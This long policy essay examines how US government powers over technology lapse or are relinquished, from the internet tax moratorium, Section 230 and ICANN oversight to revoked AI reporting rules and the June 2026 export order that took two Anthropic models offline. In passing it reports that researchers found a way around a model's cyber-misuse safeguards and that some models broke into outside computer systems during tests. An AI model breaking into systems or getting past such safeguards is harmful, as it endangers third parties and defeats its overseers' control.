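The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred states and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxing online sales more heavily than similar offline ones. States that already taxed access could keep doing so. Congress wanted time for "a fair and uniform taxing scheme" to develop, according to a Senate report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). Congress also set up a commission on electronic commerce.

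Congress never enacted such a scheme. It extended the moratorium eight times and then removed the end date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) gives the full sequence:

| Law passed in | Moratorium to end on |
|---|---|
| October 1998 | 1 October 2001 |
| 2001 | 1 November 2003 |
| 2004 | 1 November 2007 |
| 2007 | 1 November 2014 |
| September 2014 | 11 December 2014 |
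| December 2014 | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | 11 December 2015 |
| December 2015 | 22 December 2015 |
| December 2015 | 1 October 2016 |
| February 2016 | No end date |

Congress put the last five extensions in spending bills that it had to pass to keep the government open. It let the moratorium run out in November 2003, but revived it the next year and widened it to cover broadband over telephone lines, which some states had begun to tax. Thirteen states originally kept their taxes on access. Seven still had them in 2016, collecting a combined $563 million a year, and the final law made them stop after 30 June 2020.

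The moratorium survived because each time it was due to expire, members of Congress had to extend it or risk being blamed for a new tax on a bill that most households paid. The original reason for it had weakened by 2013, when only about 6 percent of people in a survey cited the cost of access as their reason for staying offline.

Congress's 1998 limit on the CFTC's swaps rules expired on time, but Congress replaced it with a permanent exclusion less than two years later. The two cases suggest that an end date is weak protection when the people who benefit from a bar are numerous or well organised, though they don't prove that temporary bars always last.

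A later Congress could repair most of the harm the tax ban has done. By one estimate, the ban costs state and local governments up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming all of them would otherwise tax internet access. But governments don't need to tax access in an emergency, and judges have read the ban narrowly. In 2019, for example, an Illinois appeals court let Chicago apply its 9 percent amusement tax to streaming services. The ban matters more as a precedent, because it suggests that a temporary moratorium can outlast its term. Erwin's Washington Times article offered the act as a model for blocking state AI laws, and mentioned that the three-year moratorium had since become permanent.

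### Section 230, a law without a regulator

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write, so someone who is defamed in a post generally has to sue the author. It also protects sites from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. The section overrides inconsistent state laws, which blocks many claims people could otherwise bring in state courts.

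Congress put no agency in charge of Section 230. Judges apply it when a company raises it in a lawsuit. Chris Cox, one of the law's two main drafters, told the House that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats".

By 2020 many conservatives believed that social media companies were suppressing their views. That May, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to ask the FCC for rules clarifying the limits of Section 230's protection, and in October FCC chairman Ajit Pai agreed to start writing them. The FCC's general counsel, Thomas Johnson, published the legal argument for the agency's authority to do so. A 1938 provision lets the FCC make rules to carry out the Communications Act, and Congress had inserted Section 230 into that act. The Supreme Court had twice held that this rulemaking power covered the 1996 amendments. Under *Chevron*, judges would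 then have to accept any reasonable FCC reading of vague phrases such as "good faith". *Brand X*, the case that had let the FCC choose a category for cable broadband, also allowed the agency to replace readings that courts had already adopted.

Critics answered that Congress had written Section 230 for courts to apply and had given the FCC nothing to enforce. They also noted that the FCC had cited the section's policy of leaving the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" when it repealed net neutrality rules two years earlier. Johnson replied that the agency would not be regulating websites, and that a narrower reading would only let private parties sue them under other laws.

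The attempt ended without a ruling on any of this. In January 2021 Pai said that there was "simply not sufficient time" to finish before he left office on 20 January (James, 2021), and that Congress should decide what came next (The Washington Times, 2021). The new acting chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had opposed the petition from the start (S&P Global). An agency that begins a rule three months before a change of administration usually runs out of time, whatever its legal powers.

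The legal argument has become much weaker since. Spiwak, who had defended the FCC's broadband strategy, points out in the Federalist Society's *Sauce for the Goose* that Johnson relied on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. Seth Cooper of the Free State Foundation, a think tank, replied that the FCC could still publish a non-binding interpretation and hope to persuade judges. Spiwak answered in the Federalist Society's *The FCC Still Can't Interpret Section 230* that judges give such an interpretation more weight if the agency has been consistent, and the FCC had been consistent only in doing nothing. Still, he partly agreed with Cooper in April 2025, when the new FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, seemed determined to act. He told Communications Daily that a formal rule was probably not supportable but that an advisory opinion might influence later cases.

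Judges have also narrowed Section 230. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it protects companies from liability but not from being sued, according to Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*. Masnick, who defends the law, thinks its main value was letting companies get weak cases dismissed early. Congress removed the protection for some sex trafficking claims in 2018. The law on platforms can therefore change without a regulator, but it changes through years of lawsuits or a new statute, and neither gives officials powers to use in an emergency.

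Many people approve of this, and the 2020 petition gives them a reason. A president who believed that platforms were biased against his side asked the FCC to expose the platforms to more lawsuits. If Congress had given the FCC clear power over content moderation in 1996, he would have had a much stronger tool.

### What the domain name contract allowed

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. The root zone file, at the top of this system, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ru, and the computers that hold each one's records. The internet works as one network largely because almost everyone uses the same list.

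Since 1998 a Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), has managed the domain name system. Until 2016 it did so under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The contract covered the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. When ICANN wanted to change the root zone file, NTIA had to approve the change before Verisign, the company that runs .com, could make it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA never refused a change. The government had no statutory authority over domain names, so the contract was the legal basis for its oversight.

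The contract mattered more as a safeguard. Internet users could expect the US government to step in if ICANN went bankrupt or fell under the control of one faction. The contract also gave Washington influence over matters it did not cover. Milton Mueller, a scholar at the Internet Governance Project, wrote that officials had used their control of the contract in 2013 to impose stricter rules on ICANN's registrars, the companies that sell domain names.

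In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's participants spent two years designing a replacement, under which a body representing them can reject ICANN's budgets and dismiss its board. Some members of Congress feared that foreign governments would gain influence, and Congress used spending laws to bar NTIA from giving up its role in the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years. The second law did not extend the bar into 2017, and House members failed to renew it in time, so this temporary bar ended, unlike the one on taxes. Four states then sued to stop the handover, but a federal court in Texas refused their request, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016 (NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016)). Later that month NTIA released Verisign from the duty to get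 its approval.

### Trying to take the role back

In June 2018 NTIA asked the public whether it should "unwind" the transition, less than two years after it took place. Senator Ted Cruz had pressed the agency on the question, according to the Internet Governance Project.

The Internet Architecture Board (2018), which oversees the development of the internet's technical standards, replied that reversing the change would be like trying to "un-pop a balloon". The organisations that use the IANA functions had rewritten their agreements with one another, and the board expected none of them to help reverse the work. ICANN had transferred the IANA trademarks and web address to a trust whose terms forbade giving them back. Most importantly, networks use the shared records voluntarily, so if Washington seized control, some operators might adopt different records and the internet could split. The board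 also saw no reason to try, since the change had gone so smoothly that "nobody noticed."

A president can restore an executive order with a signature, but renewing a lapsed contract requires the consent of the other party, which may refuse. In that respect, NTIA gave up its power more completely than the SEC did when it reinterpreted crypto law. Congress could still regulate ICANN, which remains a California corporation, and in 2018 lobbyists circulated a draft law to do so. Mueller objected that if the United States could dictate ICANN's policy, any other government could too.

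### Registration data disappears from public view

The draft law concerned Whois, the public directory of domain name owners. ICANN's contracts had required registrars to publish owners' names and contact details, which police and security researchers used to trace fraud and attacks. In May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force, with large fines for mishandling personal data. The head of NTIA, David Redl, warned that the directory would become unavailable and suggested that the EU suspend enforcement for Whois (CircleID's *A Short-Term Suspension of GDPR Enforcement on WHOIS May Be Necessary* (2018)). ICANN instead issued emergency rules that required registrars to hide the details of people the GDPR covered and allowed them to hide everyone else's.

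About 76 percent of domain records identified the owner in early 2018, but only about 11 percent did in early 2024, according to Interisle Consulting Group research reported by DNIB. Some of the drop came from registrars offering free services that list a stand-in instead of the owner. Mueller, writing a few months after the change, saw no effect on internet security and some benefit, because hijackers could no longer copy owners' details to impersonate them. But the *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (2021), by the industry anti-abuse groups M3AAWG and APWG, indicated that investigators thought the replacements under discussion at ICANN would be too slow for police and security work.

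The IANA contract would not have prevented most of this. The GDPR is European law and would have bound companies doing business in Europe even if Washington had nationalised ICANN, as Murphy pointed out in *US asks if it should take back control over ICANN* (2018). But Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) estimated that ICANN's policy let companies hide perhaps five times as much data as the GDPR required. ICANN chose to allow that excess, and if Mueller is right about 2013, officials who still held the contract might have pushed it towards a policy that let companies hide less.

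### Ukraine asks ICANN to cut off Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to impose "strict sanctions" on Russia in the domain name system, including revoking .ru and two other Russian domains (Fedorov 2022). Ukraine also asked the body that allocates internet addresses in Europe to withdraw Russia's.

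Both refused within days. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. He wrote that doing so would permanently damage trust in the system. Several registrars chose to stop serving Russian customers, and 36 internet policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, proposed a list of sanctioned domains that network operators could choose to block (Murphy 2022).

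The old contract would probably not have let Washington grant the request either. NTIA could approve or refuse changes that ICANN proposed, but it had no right to make its own. But its influence over ICANN would have made it an obvious target for pressure from Ukraine's supporters. American officials would have had to choose publicly between disappointing an ally and using the root zone as a weapon.

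### When losing the power is the aim

Defenders of the transition wanted to spare officials that choice. The Internet Governance Project argues that one body must coordinate domain names because they have to be unique worldwide, and that other governments will not trust a coordinator that answers to the United States. Private governance avoids this problem because it gives no state special authority. On this view, the US government had planned since 1998 to give up its oversight, and ICANN's refusal in 2022 showed that the design worked.

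This is a good argument, but it depends on more than the government's intent to give up the power. Congress also meant to put swaps beyond the CFTC's reach, and it was still a mistake to leave officials unable to find out who owed what. With domain names, the greater danger was that a government would misuse the power, and ICANN could still coordinate without government oversight. In May 2018 it issued emergency rules for every company that sold .com names, and did so faster than most agencies could have.

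Anyone weighing a loss of authority needs to ask who might have abused it and who could act in its absence. The first question has some force for frontier AI, since a government that can halt a company's models can also use that power to punish the company. The second is harder to answer because AI developers have no counterpart to ICANN. Network operators stay on the shared DNS root because leaving would cut them off from everyone else, but a developer that ignores a voluntary pause gains on the rivals that observe it.

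## AI orders and rules revoked or disclaimed since January 2025

By January 2025 the US government had two legal instruments that applied to every developer of frontier models. An executive order required companies to report large training runs, and an export rule required a licence to send the most advanced models abroad. The Trump administration revoked the order and announced in a press release that it would stop enforcing the rule. Neither step changed the statutes that authorized the order and the rule, but one of those statutes has an end date, and Congress has already let it lapse once.

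### Reports under a Korean War statute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest requirement relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed early in the Korean War so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 also lets the president demand information from companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had long used it to survey the suppliers of military goods.

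The order told Commerce to collect regular reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

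Officials could not use any of this to stop a training run or a release. The order gave them information they would have needed to coordinate anything, but no power to give instructions.

In September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies above the thresholds would have reported their current activities and their plans for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. BIS expected no more than fifteen companies to exceed the thresholds. It was still working on the final rule when the administration changed.

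President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's. Three days later, a second order told agencies to identify anything they had done under Order 14110 that hindered AI innovation, and to suspend or undo those actions. BIS never finalised the reporting rule.

The new administration objected to the policy but never claimed that the Defense Production Act excludes AI companies, so it left no disclaimer of authority like the ones that hurt the FDA in the tobacco case. Some industry groups and Republican politicians did make that argument, saying that Congress wrote the act to increase factory production, not to permanently monitor a few companies' safety tests. Under *Loper Bright*, the government could have cited decades of mandatory industry surveys, and its opponents could have replied that none of them resembled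 this one. No court ever decided the question. If BIS had finished the rule and then lost in court, a later president would be worse off than after the revocation.

### The Defense Production Act runs out and comes back

A president can bring the reports back only while section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force. Congress has always given the Act an expiry date, so it must be renewed repeatedly. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* show that Congress renewed it for five years in 2014 and for six in 2018. Later renewals were much shorter.

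| When Congress extended the act | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| November 2025, after a lapse of six weeks | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Probably 11 December 2026 |

The six-week lapse in autumn 2025 coincided with a government shutdown, and nobody seems to have wanted it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), four sections of the act are permanent. Section 705 is not among them, so no president could have used the act to demand reports from AI developers during the lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone told its clients that agencies also could not sign new contracts with priority ratings, which oblige a supplier to fill the government's order first.

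The latest extension of the Defense Production Act came in a stopgap spending law that keeps agencies running until 11 December 2026. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted in August lists the Act among programmes that run to the same date, so it probably expires with them unless Congress acts again. Congress may well extend it, since all three recent extensions came in stopgap spending bills or annual defence bills. On 3 December, Senate leaders took a first procedural step towards a year-end package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*.

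Congress eventually made the ban on internet access taxes permanent, but it has never made the main powers of the Defense Production Act permanent. This is probably because people would notice if the tax ban expired, while losing the power to demand reports affects nobody until an official needs it.

Still, the Defense Production Act has strong support, and presidents of both parties use it. Trump invoked it in October 2026 to raise oil production during the conflict with Iran, after determining that shortfalls threatened national defence (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). BIS, the bureau that was to question AI developers, is still questioning other companies. In November, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence, which Newsroom America lists under the act.

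Section 708, one of the four permanent sections, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in August 2020 so that makers and distributors of medical supplies could plan together during the pandemic. AI companies willing to slow down together could in principle use it too, although the section covers agreements for national defence, and lawyers would argue about whether a pause counts. Section 708 could not force a reluctant rival to join them.

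### The export rule that Commerce stopped enforcing

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025. It required licences to send advanced AI chips to most of the world and capped the number that many countries could buy. It also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The control covered closed models, whose weights are kept private, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

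The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no end date.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and had told its staff not to enforce it. News reports generally described the rule as dead.

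Commerce had not repealed the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. In its legal decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO noted that Commerce had released two versions of the press release. The web page said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the printable version said that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. A year after the press release, GAO knew of no step Commerce had taken to complete the rescission, and the rule remained legally in force but unenforced.

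On 26 February 2026 the Commerce Department sent the White House a final rule for review, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", and on 13 March it withdrew the draft, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The department's published agenda had said it meant to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with something more streamlined. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would still have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration, according to Republic World (2026), and Commerce said in March that it would not go back to Biden's rule.

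Procedure does not explain the delay. Congress exempted export rules from the usual public comment requirement, which let Biden's officials issue the Diffusion Rule so quickly, and a short final rule would have been enough to remove it.

GAO also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, because it changed what every affected company had to do. Under the Congressional Review Act, Commerce therefore had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the department had not done so or indicated whether it would. The omission may have little practical effect, since the act bars judges from reviewing most such failures.

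This way of giving up a rule is probably the easiest to reverse. A later Commerce secretary could withdraw the press release and set a new compliance date without writing a new rule. That official would struggle to punish companies for exports made in the meantime, since the government had publicly told them it would not enforce the rule, and Ripple's lawyers built a defence on much less. Congress also kept this option available by not using the Congressional Review Act against the rule, as it had against the broadband privacy rules.

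The weights control would also be less useful in an emergency than it sounds, because it covered only copies of a model leaving the country. A company could still have released a model to the American public, or let foreign customers use it over the internet while the weights stayed on American computers. Reinstating the control would give a later government a published requirement that applies to every developer above a threshold, and a list entry that it could extend.

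### A voluntary framework with a disclaimer in it

By spring 2026 the administration wanted to see frontier models before the public did. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to the Hoover Institution, it was a scaled-back version of a draft the president had withdrawn.

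Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to share it with other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

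Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This clause applies only to section 3 and does not forbid anything, though many readers took it as a promise that the government would not require approval. The order could not have created a licensing system by itself. Section 5(a) provides that the order does not impair any authority that the law gives to an agency, and section 5(c) provides that nobody can enforce the order in court. Both clauses are standard in most executive orders.

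Any statute that already allowed Commerce to restrict a model still did after 2 June. Ten days later, the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A future opponent of AI licensing could quote section 3(c) in court, but it would be poor evidence of what any statute means, because the president was describing his own order and expressed no view on what Congress had done. Section 3(c) is therefore an example of the mildest kind of restraint, leaving a power unused, and a later president could delete it in a day.

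*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained secret in mid-October, by which time Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was asking which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

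Companies already behaved as if they needed permission to release models. On 26 June OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes chief executive Sam Altman telling users that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release in early July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June, that the programme the order called voluntary required advance approval in practice.

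### The companies promise to police themselves

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The administration responded with another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is now Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the accord asks for. A company monitors its own models, an internal team and an outside auditor each confirm that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

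The accord asks for an outside audit, which Biden's Order 14110 never required. But the audit reports go to the board, and companies have no duty under the accord to show them to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Like the pledge the FCC collected from internet providers in 2020, it gives officials nothing to enforce. It does mention that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

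### How long the reports would take to restore

A president who wanted Biden's reporting requirement back after a serious accident could copy the order in a day. Officials would not have to wait for a rule, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The first reports would take longer. Biden's order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting them, and the White House announced at the end of January 2024, almost exactly on time, that companies were reporting. A president could set a shorter deadline, but companies would still have to assemble the answers and officials would have to understand them.

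The revocation did most of its damage at that second step. BIS had run a pilot, learned which questions companies could answer and written the definitions into a proposed rule. BIS could reissue the text, but a threshold from 2023 would need revising because developers now get much more capability from the same amount of computing. The experience of the people who ran the process is harder to recover, and nobody can recover the reports that companies would have filed since January 2025.

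Losing the cluster reports may harm coordination the most. If governments ever asked developers to pause, they would need to know who owned enough computing power to continue in secret. A register of clusters would be as hard to compile in the middle of an AI crisis as a record of swap positions was in 2008. Some states now require disclosures from frontier developers, but these laws differ, and an executive order of December 2025 sought to override state AI regulation.

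The administration's defenders can reply that the government has more influence over frontier models now than it had under Biden's order. In 2024 officials read what companies chose to write about their own tests, but in 2026 the NSA can examine some models itself. The government also delayed a major release simply by asking. This approach may well work better than quarterly reports for learning about a dangerous model before the public gets it, and the administration adopted it without a new statute or a finished rule.

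Much of that influence, however, depends on companies believing that the government will act against them if they refuse, and on officials treating every company alike. No public document commits the government to either. The Center for American Progress article warns that a president could use a secret process to hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. It proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. A published rule would limit officials as well as companies, and a developer asked to hold back a model could check that its competitors had received the same request.

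## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed mandatory licensing. The department acted under an export control law that Congress had passed in 2018 to address other problems.

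### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an order to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees.

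The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a specific item or transaction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to them while it was testing them.

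Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company had refused. In Sacks's account, the weakness was grave and Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the method as giving access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model.

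Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, had exposed only minor flaws, and gave users nothing they could not get from other companies' models. It also said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch. Outsiders had little basis for judging between the two accounts because Commerce did not publish its evidence when it acted.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

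Lutnick attached terms to the withdrawal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic offers more, including early access for government testers and a share of its computing power for their research. These terms are much like the conditions a regulator might attach to a licence, but Commerce negotiated them with one company, and no published rule extended them to its rivals.

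### The two provisions in the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited one regulation and one section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, carries out that act through a long set of regulations.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is "an unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists intelligence agencies in ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial, so the requirement was close to a ban.

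The letter applied to far more people than the regulation describes, including Canadian programmers and British safety testers. Commerce's best argument is probably that the regulation also covers the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer can pose online as a Canadian programmer, so a control limited to ten countries might stop very few of the people it was meant for. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in every country.

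50 U.S.C. § 4817 requires the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (GovInfo). But these controls are for technology that officials have already identified through a process that includes public notice and comment.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process for Fable and Mythos and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. They also asked for the evidence behind the finding about military intelligence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce could answer that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments. That is a sensible reading of "interim", but it is hard to reconcile with the rest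 of the sentence, which ties interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. The government would therefore have to show that a company exports something when it lets a foreigner use its model.

Under the regulations' definition of an export, reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, a company exports an item if it sends it out of the United States. It also exports technology or source code if it releases them to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns of it in a spoken or written exchange.

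A Fable 5 user sends a request to Anthropic's computers and gets back an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

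Commerce could reply that people can copy a model by using it. In a technique called distillation, a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A determined programmer can work backwards from object code, the version a computer runs, to the source code that people write, yet the regulations expressly say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make giving someone access to a model one.

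The comparison is limited because the exemption for object code applies only inside the United States. For users abroad, the government could focus on the answers Anthropic sends them. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might contain such information.

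But the letter applied the licence requirement to the two models as a whole, without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items they might help someone build. Rozenshtein adds that a worry about some answers could justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

### The listing that Commerce had abandoned

Officials would have had a firmer legal basis if they had put export controls on the models' weights, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, because the weights are the technology itself. Commerce had not completed the rule's repeal, as GAO found in May, although both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat its controls on weights as gone. Officials could perhaps have resumed enforcing the rule, but that would have meant reviving a Biden policy they had publicly disowned.

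Even so, the listing would not have taken Fable 5 offline, because its weights never leave the company's servers when people use it. According to Rozenshtein, a control on the weights would have affected mainly Anthropic employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, including some the company might have needed to fix the problem. Commerce could have defended such a control far more easily in court.

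Sanctions law offered no better legal basis. The Harvard essay considers whether the Treasury could have acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute in the 2026 tariff case. The Treasury already uses that act to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

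### Plausible, or novel and uncertain

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded that the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". The Harvard essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The two assessments differ less than these phrases suggest. Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, before the letter became public, and was partly comparing the order with the Pentagon's attempt that February to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He asked whether export law could apply to AI models at all. The essay could examine the provisions Commerce had cited, and it assesses whether they supported this order.

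Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both doubt that remote use counts as an export. They note that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring foreign use of controlled American technology over the internet under export law, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law covered such use.

In court, the three advisory opinions would probably count for more than the bill. BIS had told companies for years that remote access was not an export, so under *Loper Bright* its lawyers would face the same difficulty the FDA had with tobacco, on a smaller scale. They could argue that the opinions concerned ordinary business software and that nobody at the bureau had in mind a model that finds and exploits security flaws. That is a fair argument for changing a policy, though it gives less support for changing the meaning of "export".

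### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated with the government, and one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company with some Canadian developers working in Canada, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Fable 5. On 23 June, the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

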